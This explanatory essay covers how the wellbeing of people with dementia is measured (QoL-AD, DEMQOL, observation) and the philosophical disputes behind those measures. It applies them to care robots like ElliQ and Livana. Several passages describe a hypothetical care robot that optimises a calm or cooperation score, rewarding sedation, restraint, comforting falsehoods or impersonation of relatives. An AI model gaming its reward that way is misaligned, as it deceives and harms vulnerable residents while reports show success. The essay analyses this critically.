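# Measuring the wellbeing of people with dementia, and what goes wrong when a care robot optimizes the measure

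## Dementia, wellbeing measures and care robots: the background

Caregivers often have to judge the wellbeing of someone with dementia from very little evidence. *Identifying and managing apathy in people with dementia living in nursing homes* (Nijsten, Smalbrugge and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with relatives and staff in the Netherlands. One relative described a mother who at some point sat down in a chair and stayed there. A resident like this may be content to sit in company, or she may have given up expecting anything from the day. One care worker checked whether a resident's face looked relaxed or miserable, but others found that residents with so little initiative often showed no emotion.

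Wellbeing measures are the questionnaires, ratings and behaviour counts that researchers and care homes use to make such judgements less haphazard. They now matter to engineers too, because a robot that keeps a person with dementia company, or prompts them to eat, needs some signal of whether it is helping. The easiest signals to collect are calm and cooperation, and the woman in the chair would score well on both.

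### What dementia does

Dementia is a decline in memory, thinking and the ability to carry out daily activities. Many diseases and injuries of the brain can cause it. Alzheimer's disease is the most common and contributes to 60–70% of cases, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Dementia* (2026). WHO estimates that 57 million people had dementia in 2021 and that there are nearly 10 million new cases a year. Dementia has no cure and gets worse over time.

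Doctors usually divide the course of dementia into an early (mild), a middle (moderate) and a late (severe) stage. Early on, a person forgets recent events, loses track of time and has trouble finding words, but still manages most tasks alone. In the middle stage they need more and more help. According to *Understanding Dementia*, by the hospital group Saint Luke's, they may wander, fail to recognise friends and relatives, or become restless and moody. By the late stage they depend on others for the basic activities of living. The boundaries are loose, and each stage can last from months to years.

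Memory and language loss limit what we can learn by asking people with dementia about their wellbeing. To answer a question about the past week, a person has to remember the week and put the answer into words. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) write in *Event-Specific Emotional Expression of Persons with Dementia in Long-Term Care* that both abilities decline fairly early, while the ability to express emotion lasts into the late stage. They add that care staff do not know how to interpret these expressions. They filmed residents during personal care, meals and activities. The first 13 participants averaged 4.38 out of 30 on a standard test of cognition, which indicates severe dementia.

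Facial expressions can also mislead, though the research on them conflicts. *Facial emotion expressivity in patients with Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease* reports reduced facial expression in 14 of 24 people with Alzheimer's, an impairment similar to the one in Parkinson's disease. The review *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* describes a 1991 study of four patients who showed fewer complex expressions. It also describes a 2012 study in which cognitive deficits were associated with more facial expressions overall, after controlling for apathy. A lack of expression is therefore weak evidence of a flat mood, and frequent expressions may not reveal much about mood either.

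People with dementia can also lose insight into their own impairments, which clinicians call anosognosia. Gallingani, Tondelli and colleagues (2025), in *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias*, report estimates ranging from 20% to 80% of people with Alzheimer's dementia. They suspect that differences in method and severity explain the range. Insight generally declines as dementia advances, although some studies found no change. It can also fluctuate, and a person can lose it in one area of life while keeping it in another, according to the systematic review *Awareness of the condition in people living with dementia*. For example, someone may know that their memory is failing but not realise that their behaviour has changed.

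Across the 46 studies that Gallingani and colleagues reviewed, the most common finding was that people with less insight were less depressed and more apathetic. Apathy, meaning diminished interest, initiative and emotional response, is the most frequent neuropsychiatric symptom of dementia. Nijsten and colleagues cite rates of 54% in mild, 59% in moderate and 43% in severe dementia. Yet nursing homes seldom diagnose it. Staff respond to agitation, the restless, vocal or aggressive behaviour that observers take as a sign of distress, because it disrupts their working day. Apathy does not, and one professional in the Dutch study described it as challenging behaviour that was not difficult for staff.

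Both readings of the quiet resident have some support, though the people they describe might look much alike to an observer. One woman with apathy told Nijsten and colleagues that it was pleasant enough to sit with other people without joining the conversation. The relative whose mother stayed in her chair recalled that when the family once took her to the zoo as a treat, she ignored the animals and asked to go home. By contrast, *Living Inside the Walls*, a review of studies of older people in long-term care, describes residents who withdrew because fixed routines left no room for their social needs. In *Emotions, action strategies and expectations of health professionals and people with dementia*, a Swiss study of the COVID-19 restrictions, a daughter suspected that her parents had dropped their usual activities because they had resigned themselves to a hopeless situation.

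### Quality of life, wellbeing and life satisfaction

Dementia researchers use several overlapping terms for how well a person's life is going. Quality of life is the broadest and by far the most studied. A common definition is a person's own perception of their position in life, given their culture, goals, expectations and concerns. Questionnaires that measure it cover topics such as health, mood, relationships and everyday functioning. Some researchers study only health-related quality of life, though dementia affects so much of a person's life that this is hard to separate from the rest.

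Wellbeing, often called "subjective wellbeing", means that a person judges their present situation favourably and has a good balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings. Life satisfaction covers a longer period and concerns whether the person's life is, and has been, good, with purpose and some control over it.

These notions also differ in who rates them. People with dementia usually rate their own life satisfaction, but someone else usually rates their wellbeing, even though it is subjective. For quality of life, researchers use either kind of rating, and sometimes both. Two studies that both claim to have improved "wellbeing" may therefore have asked different people about different things. Deciding which of these notions to measure requires a judgment about what is good for the person, which no questionnaire can settle.

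### Three sources of evidence, and no true value behind them

Whatever term a study uses for wellbeing, the evidence comes from three sources. The person with dementia can answer questions, a relative or care worker can answer questions about them, or an observer or sensor can record how often they shout, pace, smile, sleep or join in.

Researchers can't check a measure of wellbeing against a reference instrument, as an engineer can with a new thermometer, because part of what they want to know is how life feels to the person, and nobody else has access to that. Even the person's own report depends on memory, language and insight, all of which dementia damages.

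A common way to measure insight in people with dementia is to ask the person and a carer the same questions and treat the gap between their answers as unawareness, which assumes that the carer is right. *Awareness of social functioning in people with dementia* used this method in a group of whom 80% had mild dementia, and found no link between awareness and severity. The paper suggests, as one explanation, that carers' ratings may become less reliable as the illness advances, with relatives continuing to rate the person as they used to be. If the person and the relative both overestimate how well the person functions, the gap between their answers stays small even though both are wrong.

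Gallingani and colleagues describe another method, which compares how well people think they did on a cognitive test with how well they actually did. It works because a test has a score, but there is no comparable score for how good somebody's week was.

*Awareness of disease and Quality of Life of People with Alzheimer's Disease* (Nogueira, Belfort and colleagues, 2025), a Brazilian study of 179 people with the disease, found lower quality of life among the 32 participants with preserved awareness than among the 88 whose awareness was mildly impaired. The ratings fit two explanations. People with less insight may overlook real troubles and so rate their lives too highly, or knowing about the illness may itself make people unhappy, so that life really does feel better to those who know less.

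Observing behaviour doesn't rely on a resident's memory or words, but the behaviour still has to be interpreted, as the quiet resident shows. Agreement among the sources raises confidence, but they can all miss the same problem. If a resident no longer notices what she has lost, her son has got used to it and the log contains no incidents, the three sources would agree and all miss the loss.

### Two meanings of "proxy", and other terms

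The word "proxy" is confusing here because two fields use it differently. In dementia research, a proxy is a person who answers on behalf of another. Some researchers reserve the term for someone who tries to answer as the person would, and call a relative who gives their own opinion an "informant", but many papers ignore this distinction. In statistics and machine learning, a proxy is a quantity used in place of another that is harder to measure. If a robot used a son's ratings of his father as its score, the son would be a proxy in the first sense and the ratings would be a proxy in the second.

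From here on, "proxy" means only a person who answers on behalf of someone with dementia, and "stand-in measure" means a measure used in place of wellbeing itself. Any of the three sources can supply a stand-in measure, including the answers of the person with dementia.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Self-rating | The person with dementia's own answers to a quality-of-life questionnaire |
| Proxy rating | Answers that a relative or care worker gives about the person |
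| Stand-in measure | Any quantity that takes the place of the wellbeing it should track |
| Quality-of-life instrument | A questionnaire or observation scale with fixed items and a scoring rule |
| Agitation count | A number built from how often observers, staff logs or sensors register agitation |
| Antipsychotic | A drug from a class, often sedating, that doctors give to some people with dementia to reduce agitation |
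| Standardized mean difference | The gap between two averages, expressed in standard deviations |
| Reward function | The rule that gives a learning robot its score for each step, which training then maximizes |
| Held-out measure | A measure of wellbeing that plays no part in the robot's training and that the robot never sees |

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people make it a target. An agitation count is vulnerable to this because it falls when a resident feels better, but also when she gives up or when a drug sedates her. WHO reports that care homes for older people in many countries use physical and chemical restraints extensively.

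### Care robots in 2026

The care robots in use in 2026 mostly talk to people, remind them of things and keep them company. One of the best established is ElliQ, a tabletop device from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics that looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head beside a screen. It went on sale in 2022. Unlike a smart speaker, it starts conversations itself. It greets people who enter the room, suggests exercises and reminds them to take their medication. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an 88-year-old owner who likes its company and sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone. Users can correct the robot this way only if they are able to tell it what they want.

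ElliQ is a product for older adults in general, but some of its users have dementia. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* profiles a 63-year-old woman with early-onset Alzheimer's disease who received hers through a Maryland state agency. Wessling (2023) reported in *NYSOFA combats aging adult loneliness with ElliQ robot* that New York's Office for the Aging had placed the device with more than 800 people by August 2023. Using its own data, the programme credited ElliQ with a 95% reduction in loneliness and counted more than 30 interactions a day for some users. The interaction count shows that people use the device, but not that they are less lonely, and a pilot's own data are weak evidence for so large an effect.

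A robot in Durham, New Hampshire, does more of a carer's work, but for only one household. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes the project, which a University of New Hampshire laboratory runs in the home of Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has a traumatic brain injury and dementia. Several times a day, a wheeled Stretch 4 robot that the family calls Robbie prompts him to eat lunch, drink water or exercise. For exercise, it asks for a yes or a no and plays a workout video on its screen if he agrees. Because a yes is easy to log, it would be tempting to use it as a measure of success.

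The French trial of Livana, a telephone voice with no robot body, comes closest to using AI simply to keep people calm. In a care home in Septfonds, in south-west France, seven of 29 residents are trying it, according to Blick's *En France, l'IA se met au service des malades d'Alzheimer* (2026). Families supply happy memories, and the home's psychologist helps configure the system. An 83-year-old resident talked for about ten minutes with a voice that played her grandson, then tired of it and handed the phone back. The home uses Livana to settle residents during severe agitation without medication, and to keep them occupied when too few staff are on duty. Keeping residents occupied helps a short-staffed home whether or not it helps the residents, and a count of calm minutes would not show whether they benefited.

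The borrowed voice also makes cooperation harder to interpret. *Social Robots for People with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of physical robots and found that people with dementia alternate between recognising the robot as a machine and responding to it as a living being. It also cites work suggesting that people may cooperate more readily with a robot that resembles someone they trust. A resident who does what the voice suggests may be showing trust in her grandson rather than the robot.

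China has gone further with robots in institutions. In *How large is China's companion robot market?*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Li, Chen and Yu (2026) report that the Shenzhen Nursing Home brought in its first robots in 2019 and uses them to lead tai chi, play chess, deliver supplies, fold clothes and listen to residents' stories. The article covers elder care broadly and gives no figures on residents with dementia.

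Language models, which generate text in response to text, now produce much of the conversation in such products. Typically, software transcribes the person's speech and sends it to the model with stored facts about them and the operator's instructions. The machine then speaks the model's reply. Designers can also let the model choose from a list of permitted actions, such as starting a video or messaging a relative. Some designs keep part of the behaviour under fixed rules. One example is the device for cognitive stimulation in older adults in the usability study *A Hybrid Rule- and Large Language Model–Based Embodied Voice Assistant (GRACE)*.

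Newer models also take in images and sound, and an industry analyst told Li and colleagues that these models are enabling robots to recognise emotion and start conversations. The manufacturer UBTECH says its emotion model is more than 90% accurate across more than 20 emotions. Any such figure measures how well the model agrees with labels people assigned, and those labels are uncertain for a person whose face no longer shows much emotion.

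A robot that learns for itself how to keep a resident calm would try an action, receive a score from its reward function, and shift towards actions that scored well. Because it would make many bad choices early in training, researchers turn to simulation, where a program plays the resident. The simulated resident calms down under whatever conditions the programmer chose. Success shows that the robot can discover those conditions, but it is little evidence of how the robot would do with a real person. The accounts from Septfonds, Durham and the ElliQ programmes describe no robot that trains itself on a resident's calm. The Shenzhen home may come closer. Its vice president told Li and colleagues that its robots have improved through training in real settings and feedback on their tasks, but did not specify what counts as good feedback.

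## Deciding what the measure should stand for

Anyone defining good feedback for a care robot first has to decide what makes a life with dementia go well. Two people can agree on everything they saw during an afternoon in a care home and still disagree about whether it was a good afternoon for the resident.

Take a woman who goes to the front door at about four every day. She says her children will soon be home from school and she has to cook their dinner. The children are in their fifties. If the door is locked, she rattles the handle and shouts. A care worker could walk with her, ask about the children, and perhaps end up peeling potatoes with her in the home's kitchen. Someone could distract her with music or a video, or tell her the comforting falsehood that her daughter has phoned and the children have already eaten. Or staff could keep her seated, with a fixed tray across her chair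 or by telling her to sit down each time she gets up.

Any of these might leave her quiet by five o'clock, and an agitation count taken then would not distinguish between them. Philosophers and dementia researchers would tell them apart in different ways.

### A pleasant afternoon and a good life

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, asked whether carers should make the rest of life as pleasant as possible for a person with dementia, or do whatever makes that person's life as a whole better. These aims can conflict. A man with dementia may want care that makes him a serious burden to his family, although we may think people lead better lives when they are not a burden.

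In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying a meal or avoiding boredom. Critical interests concern whether the things one values come about, whether or not one feels the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of a sailor who cares about preserving his wooden boat. Looking after the boat serves that interest even after his death. But giving a woman dolls she no longer enjoys does not serve her childhood interest in dolls. Bae, in *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives*, quotes another difference between the two kinds. People who do not share a person's tastes "are not making a mistake", but someone whose critical interests fail is worse off.

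Dworkin's test case was Margo, a real woman with dementia whom Andrew Firlik, a medical student, had described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia, and that she has now fallen ill with something treatable. He concluded that doctors should let her die, and that this would both respect her autonomy and be good for her.

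Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, sets out the argument that dying would be good for such a patient. On this argument, the document expresses a critical interest, and critical interests matter more to how well a life goes than experiential interests, the only kind the patient has left at this stage of the disease. Satisfying a critical interest can benefit someone who does not appreciate it, so the old wish outweighs the present enjoyment. The idea that people can benefit without noticing fits how they think about their families, though it may sound odd. Parents want their children to do well, and few would settle for falsely believing that their children are.

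The woman at the door left no instructions about her afternoons. Dworkin treated only a person's actual past decisions about their present situation as binding, so her family's guess about what she would have chosen is not binding, though it can still help show what is good for her. If she prized honesty and independence all her life, the falsehood and the tray make her life worse, even on days when she minds neither. If she dreaded making a scene, distracting her before she reaches the door may be good for her. A measure that reflects this would need a record of what she valued, ideally in her own words from early in the illness, and a log of whether her care respected those values. Her mood would also count, but with less weight.

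Hawkins rejects the conclusion about dying. People sometimes achieve exactly what they valued after careful thought, then find that they are no better off by their own standards. Hawkins argues that antibiotics are best for a patient who enjoys her life and has told her carers that she fears death. Respect for her earlier choice might still be a reason to withhold them, but that is a separate question from her wellbeing. This distinction is useful for measurement because a log of disregarded wishes might be evidence that a home treats residents disrespectfully without being evidence that their lives are going worse.

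### The person who is there now

The law professor Rebecca Dresser has argued against Dworkin for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of her early arguments was that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so there is no use in serving interests the patient no longer has. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Dresser argued that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and participate in their lives. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she added that society has moral and legal duties to safeguard people with disabilities, and that these duties limit the power of such directives.

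Much of the case for Dresser's position rests on how little a healthy person knows about living with dementia. Wijsbek (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, uses the term "response-shift problem" for the question of whether a competent person can foresee what it will be like. Even Dworkin, who defends past choices, conceded that people are not the best judges of their interests in circumstances they have never encountered. He bases his defence instead on people's right to shape their own lives.

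If only present experience and participation count, the walk is the best response when she enjoys it most. A video would be as good if she enjoyed it as much and followed it with as much interest. The falsehood is acceptable if it relieves her and she never sees through it. The tray is bad if it leaves her frightened, sore or bored. A measure would have to track her feelings and involvement through the whole afternoon, and for enough weeks to show whether the story about the phone call stopped working or made her suspicious. Recording whether she is calm at five o'clock would not be enough, since a bored person can be calm.

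People who judge wellbeing by the person's present life still disagree about what counts. *Remaining True to Ourselves* quotes a strict view, that it is "nonsense" to claim that dignity or privacy affects the wellbeing of many patients with severely compromised mental abilities. *Advance decisions in dementia* defends a broader view, that people with dementia keep some right to make their own choices because doing so gives them a sense of liberty. On the broader view, a woman who walks out of the door because she decided to gains something that a well-timed video wouldn't give her. A measure based on this view would need to record how often she gets to do what she tries to do.

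### Wanting and valuing

In her 1999 article *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework but disputes the premise that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. She argues that they can still value things, which is more than wanting them. A resident who wants ice cream would not think she had failed if the craving passed, but a mother who believes her children ought to have a proper dinner would think it wrong to stop caring whether they did. Dworkin thought that critical interests require a sense of one's life as a whole, which people at Margo's stage have lost. Jaworska replies that someone can hold a conviction about what matters without being able to see her life as a whole.

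Jaworska's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry divides autonomy into two abilities, holding values and working out how to act on them. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still believe that helping others is good, yet be too confused to see how to help anyone. On this view, their values still have authority, and the carer's job includes working out how to act on them.

This gives the most sympathetic reading of the woman at the door. She is mistaken about the year but not in caring about her family. It would be better to help her act on that care, for example by helping to cook the evening meal or ringing her daughter. A video might cheer her up, but it would not let her do that.

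The falsehood is harder to judge. If she wants her children to have enough to eat, a carer could truthfully tell her that they do, without inventing a phone call. If she values looking after them herself, the same reassurance removes her reason to act and gives her nothing to do instead. A measure would therefore have to record what she was trying to achieve and whether she achieved it in some form. Carers could learn more by telling her truthfully that the children are well and seeing whether she still wants to cook. But they could also misread her as acting out of maternal duty when she goes to the door because she is hungry or because the day staff are putting on their coats.

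### How other people treat her

In *On being a person*, the psychologist Tom Kitwood focused on the people around the resident rather than on her mind. He described personhood as a standing that people give one another in relationships, which involves recognition, respect and trust. He borrowed the philosopher Martin Buber's distinction between dealing with someone at a distance, as an "It", and meeting them openly and with no hidden purpose, as a "Thou". A home could provide an accurate diagnosis, a detailed care plan and pleasant rooms without anyone ever meeting the resident as a "Thou".

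Kitwood used the term "malignant social psychology" for treatment that undermines personhood, and stressed that kind and well-intentioned people often engage in it. Pavilion Publishing (2021) gives care workers short definitions of its forms, and several apply to the afternoon at the door. "Treachery" means using trickery or deception to manipulate someone into doing or not doing something. The invented phone call is treachery, and so is the video if its purpose is to trick her out of leaving. The tray is "imposition", which means forcing a person to do something. Telling her bluntly that her children grew up long ago risks "invalidation", a failure to acknowledge her reality. Going with her avoids all three, and letting her cook as well avoids "disempowerment", which means not letting people use the abilities they have.

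A measure based on this view would have to record what the staff or the robot did as well as how she reacted. The falsehood would lower the afternoon's score even if she smiled at it.

The same school of thought also produced a list of signs to look for in residents. Kitwood, Buckland and Petre observed 132 people with dementia in 26 care homes. Their signs of wellbeing begin with "assertion of desire", and their signs of ill-being include apathy, withdrawal and passivity. The woman's insistence on leaving would therefore count as a sign of wellbeing, whereas an agitation count would record it as a problem. Fear or intense anger at the locked door would count as ill-being, but the researchers stressed that a person can have high levels of both, which a single net score would hide. Training materials still treat assertiveness as a sign of wellbeing. *The Bradford Well-being Profile* (Forester-Morgan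 and Mould, 2022) counts it as a positive sign when a person can challenge someone who is trying to make them do something they do not want to do.

The evidence for the list is modest. The list predicted the researchers' overall judgements of each resident with around 80% agreement, but the researchers had supplied both the observations and the judgements. They acknowledged that other people's judgements would have been a better check.

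Kitwood's definition of personhood has a weakness too. If others give personhood, it seems they could also withhold it, and a neglected resident would then be less of a person when she most needs protection. Jan Dewing, in a commentary on Kitwood's chapter, points out that separating "person" from "human being" creates a need for criteria for who counts as a person, and these soon become fraught. A designer can accept Kitwood's account of damaging treatment without settling this. But the account leaves doubt about how much a robot could offer on the walk. It could avoid lying and coercion, but Kitwood suggested Buber might say that no one has yet engaged with a computer as "Thou".

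### Several scores instead of one

M. Powell Lawton, an American psychologist of ageing, argued in *Assessing Quality-of-Life in Alzheimer-Disease Research* (1997) that an assessment needs both subjective and objective components. Lawton's model has four sectors: how competently a person functions, their environment, their own view of the parts of their life, and their psychological wellbeing. For dementia, *Evaluating an interactive tool that reasons about quality of life* lists six domains from Lawton's work: daily living skills, meaningful use of time, cognitive functioning, physical health, socially appropriate behaviour, and a favourable balance of positive over negative emotion.

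If the domains are scored separately and never added up, a gain in one cannot conceal a loss in another. Keeping the woman seated might improve her score for socially appropriate behaviour while leaving her with no meaningful use of her time. Cooking with a care worker would score well on time use and daily living, and probably on emotion. The video would score well to the extent that it engaged her. However, none of the six domains covers honesty, so the falsehood would lower her scores only if it affected her mood or behaviour.

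Adding up the domains means weighting them, which brings back the disagreement about what matters most. *Significance of quality of care for quality of life* sorted the 13 items of a common questionnaire, the QoL-AD, into Lawton's four sectors: five under competence, two under environment, three under perceived quality of life and three under psychological wellbeing. Each item is scored from 1 to 4, so the total can vary by 39 points. Competence accounts for 15 of them and the mood item for only 3. If a woman's memory and energy scores each fell by one point and her mood score rose by one, her total would fall. These weights follow from how many items each sector happens to contain.

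According to *Scalability and internal consistency of the German version*, a later model by Jonker and colleagues weighted the sectors differently, making psychological wellbeing the central indicator. None of the 13 items covers whether a person can go where she wants, although *Determinants of quality of life in French nursing home residents* identified a desire for independence and freedom as a theme.

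Accompanying the woman is good on all of these views, provided she enjoys it, and the fixed tray is bad on most of them. The main disagreement is over distracting her and telling her a comforting falsehood, which are also the responses a machine could supply most easily. A telephone voice like the one in Septfonds, which plays the part of a resident's relative, could do both in one call.

### When contentment comes from expecting less

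Suppose staff keep the woman seated every afternoon for two months, and she stops trying to leave. She now sits quietly at four o'clock, looks content and says she is fine. Has her life improved?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies his remaining desires. Fischer (2009), in *Our Stories*, concludes that the injury has harmed the man even though it causes him no unpleasant experiences. Dworkin's distinction offers an explanation, since the man's critical interests can no longer be fulfilled. The same would be true of the woman in the chair if she had valued her independence.

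Her contentment is harder to fault if wellbeing depends only on a person's inner experience, a view philosophers call experientialism. The standard objection to this view is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its user any experiences they like while they lie unaware in a laboratory. The story about the daughter's phone call works like a small experience machine. But Kraut (2024) suggests that Plato and Aristotle could have accepted experientialism, because they ranked the experience of being a good human being above the pleasure an oyster gets from food. An experientialist who accepts that ranking can say that the woman's inner life has become poorer even though it is no less pleasant.

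A simpler complaint, which Dresser could share, is that the woman might have enjoyed the kitchen more than the chair. If so, she has lost something even if she does not miss it. A rating of her present mood cannot reveal this loss, because it does not measure how she would have felt in the kitchen.

Not all such contentment is suspect, though. *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* argues that dementia transforms people and that the preferences they have afterwards are legitimate. Many people with other disabilities come to like lives they once dreaded, and telling them they have merely lowered their standards would be insulting. The disease may also have ended her daily distress by erasing the thought of the children's dinner, and someone who cares about her present experience can be glad of that.

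For Jaworska, it matters whether she still holds the value. If she thinks she ought to be cooking but has learned that nobody will let her, her quietness hides a failure to help her. If she can no longer value anything, Hawkins notes, Jaworska's approach allows her earlier values to count again. Kitwood's followers would worry in either case if she had become passive. Kitwood and colleagues described someone with little or no social contact and no visible ill-being as "alive but dying", but an early version of Dementia Care Mapping, the observation method that grew from Kitwood's work, gave that state a slightly positive score.

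To tell resignation from a change of heart, a measure would need a history of what she used to attempt and how people responded, as well as a new chance for her to try. Staff could open the kitchen at four o'clock and invite her in. If she picks up a peeler and starts working, she was missing something during the quiet afternoons in the chair. If she declines, the result is harder to interpret, as it was with the mother who ignored the animals at the zoo. She may no longer want to cook, or she may no longer believe that anyone means the offer.

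## Asking the person with dementia

Staff who wonder whether the woman still wants to cook can also ask her. They may learn more from a conversation than from any form, but conversations are hard to compare. Researchers who want to compare residents, or track one resident over time, use interviews with fixed questions and answer choices. Two common ones are the Quality of Life in Alzheimer's Disease scale (QoL-AD) and DEMQOL.

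### QoL-AD, and one interview scored

Rebecca Logsdon of the University of Washington created the QoL-AD scale in 1996, according to the University of Minnesota's *Quality of Life in Alzheimer's Disease Scale*. The person with dementia rates 13 parts of their life as poor (1 point), fair (2), good (3) or excellent (4). Totals range from 13 to 52, and a higher total means better quality of life.

Under Age UK's *Instructions for Interviewers*, the interviewer sees the person alone and gives them a copy of the form to follow. The interviewer reads out each question with all four possible answers, and the person circles a word, points to it or says it. If the person's answers are all the same or indicate confusion, the interviewer should clarify the question but must never suggest an answer. The interviewer may stop if the person cannot manage two or more items.

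Suppose the woman at the door, a widow, gives these answers one morning.

| Item | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health | Good | 3 |
| Energy | "It varies." The interviewer asks about most of the time lately: fair | 2 |
| Mood | Good | 3 |
| Living situation | Poor | 1 |
| Memory | Good | 3 |
| Family | Excellent | 4 |
| Marriage | As she is a widow, the interviewer asks about the person closest to her, her daughter: excellent | 4 |
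| Friends | "I haven't any." The interviewer asks whether she enjoys anyone's company outside the family, and she names a woman at her table: good | 3 |
| Self as a whole | Good | 3 |
| Ability to do chores | Poor | 1 |
| Ability to do things for fun | Fair | 2 |
| Money | She hesitates. The interviewer explains that only her feelings about it matter: fair | 2 |
| Life as a whole | Good | 3 |
| **Total** | | **34** |

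The woman's total of 34 doesn't show that she answered "poor" twice, for the place where she lives and for doing chores. Someone who answered "good" eight times and "fair" five times would get the same total. Her two "poor" answers fit what she does every afternoon. She also rates her memory as "good", although she thinks her middle-aged children are at school. The interviewer still records 3 points for that answer, because the scoring doesn't correct for poor insight.

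A version for care homes might suit her better. According to APTA's *Quality of Life in Alzheimer Disease*, it leaves out money and marriage and adds four items, including the ability to make one's own life choices. It has 15 items and a maximum score of 60, so its totals can't be compared with those from the original.

Some studies also include a carer's answers, giving the person's own total twice the weight. If a care worker's ratings of the woman came to 28, her combined score would be (2 × 34 + 28) ÷ 3 = 32. The person's own ratings may therefore carry only two-thirds of the weight in a published "QoL-AD score".

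### DEMQOL

A British team, Smith, Lamping and colleagues (2005), developed DEMQOL and describe it in *Measurement of health-related quality of life for people with dementia*. They wrote 73 questions, drawing partly on interviews with people with dementia and their carers. They tried these on 130 people with dementia, dropped the questions that performed badly, and tested the remaining 28 on 101 people.

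All the questions on King's College London's *DEMQOL (version 4)* form concern the past week. Thirteen are about feelings, six about memory and nine about everyday life. The answers "a lot", "quite a bit", "a little" and "not at all" earn 1, 2, 3 and 4 points respectively. For five pleasant feelings, such as being cheerful or confident, the scorer reverses the points so that "a lot" earns 4. Totals run from 28 to 112, and higher is better. A final question about overall quality of life does not count towards the total.

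In the parts on memory and everyday life, the interviewer asks how worried the person has been. A man who forgets names all day but doesn't mind scores the same on that question as a man who forgets none. This makes sense if quality of life is the person's own perception, but it also means the score can rise when someone becomes less aware of their own difficulties.

One question about feelings is whether the woman in the chair has felt in the past week that there were things she wanted to do but couldn't. While she still wants to get to the kitchen, she might answer "a lot" and score 1 point. If she gives up wanting to, she might answer "not at all" and score 4, although nobody has let her cook.

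Under Brighton and Sussex Medical School's interviewer's manual, *DEMQOL and DEMQOL-Proxy*, interviewers begin with a practice question about enjoying television and ask "Why is that?" to check that the person has understood. They may repeat a question as often as necessary but may not rephrase it. If the person struggles with the first five questions, the interviewer suggests a ten-minute break, then tries the next part of the form and stops if the person struggles with another five.

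The manual also covers answers that don't fit the four options. If someone just says "yes", the interviewer repeats the options, then narrows them to "a lot", "quite a bit" and "a little". If someone talks about what they can do, the interviewer asks how much that worries them.

### How far into dementia the interviews work

Researchers usually measure the severity of dementia with the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a short test of orientation, memory and attention with a maximum score of 30. Smith and colleagues concluded that DEMQOL is appropriate only for people who score 10 or more.

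Some people with more severe dementia have been able to complete the QoL-AD. Thorgrimsen, Selwood and colleagues (2003), in *Whose Quality of Life Is It Anyway?*, reported that some people who scored as low as 3 on the cognitive test completed it satisfactorily. Hoe, Katona and colleagues (2005), in *Use of the QOL-AD for measuring quality of life*, studied 79 people in and around London who scored below 12. They obtained complete questionnaires for 41 of them, and for 37 of the 52 who scored between 3 and 11. Another five people answered, but their carers did not complete the carer's part. Most of the rest answered no questions. The researchers thought these people had difficulty choosing from an abstract list, since they did answer some questions on the cognitive test. Even those who completed the interview could not remember the instructions, so the interviewers repeated them at every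 question.

People can also lose the ability to answer during a study. Six months later, 17 of the 37 completed QoL-AD again. Six had died or declined, and the other 14 took part in an interview but did not complete the questionnaire.

*Quality of life of people with dementia in residential care homes* obtained questionnaires from both the resident and staff for 119 of 238 residents in 24 British homes. An average of self-ratings can therefore leave out a large share of a home's residents, and those left out tend to be the most impaired.

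### What the scores can detect

Validation studies usually begin with Cronbach's alpha, which measures, with a maximum of 1, how closely the answers to different items rise and fall together. For QoL-AD, Thorgrimsen and colleagues found 0.82 and Hoe and colleagues 0.78. For DEMQOL, *Goal-oriented cognitive rehabilitation in early-stage dementia* cites 0.87. These are good figures, but they do not show that people considered each question. If half of a group answered "good" to every question and the other half answered "fair", alpha would be 1.

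Asking the same people again after a short interval is a better test. For both instruments, the correlation between the first and second scores is about 0.76. The figure for QoL-AD comes from Western University's *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly*.

The retest figure gives a rough estimate of how much one person's score can move by chance. *Mobility of Vulnerable Elders (MOVE)* puts the standard deviation of QoL-AD at 6 points. The typical error of one interview is then 6 × √(1 − 0.76), or about 2.9 points. A difference between two interviews contains two such errors, so its typical error is 2.9 × √2, or about 4.2 points. If a person's quality of life hasn't changed, their two scores will be within about 8 points of each other 95% of the time. If the woman's total rises from 34 to 39, nobody can be confident that her life has improved. But in a trial with 100 people, the typical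 error of the average change is only about 0.4 points. QoL-AD can therefore detect modest effects in groups, but it is imprecise for judging how one person's month went.

It is harder to establish whether the scores track quality of life. Thorgrimsen and colleagues found that QoL-AD correlated at 0.69 with another dementia questionnaire and at 0.54 with the EQ-5D, a short general health questionnaire. These correlations show that the instruments measure something in common, but that could include a shared bias.

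Hoe and colleagues found more informative correlations in severe dementia. Quality-of-life scores were higher in people who managed daily activities better (0.55) and reported better mood (0.58), and lower in people who were more apathetic (−0.40). The correlation with agitation was 0.05. A sample of 37 is too small to rule out a moderate link, and the carers' answers made up one-third of each score. Still, the result doesn't support using calm as a stand-in for quality of life, and it suggests that a quiet, apathetic resident may be more of a concern than an agitated one.

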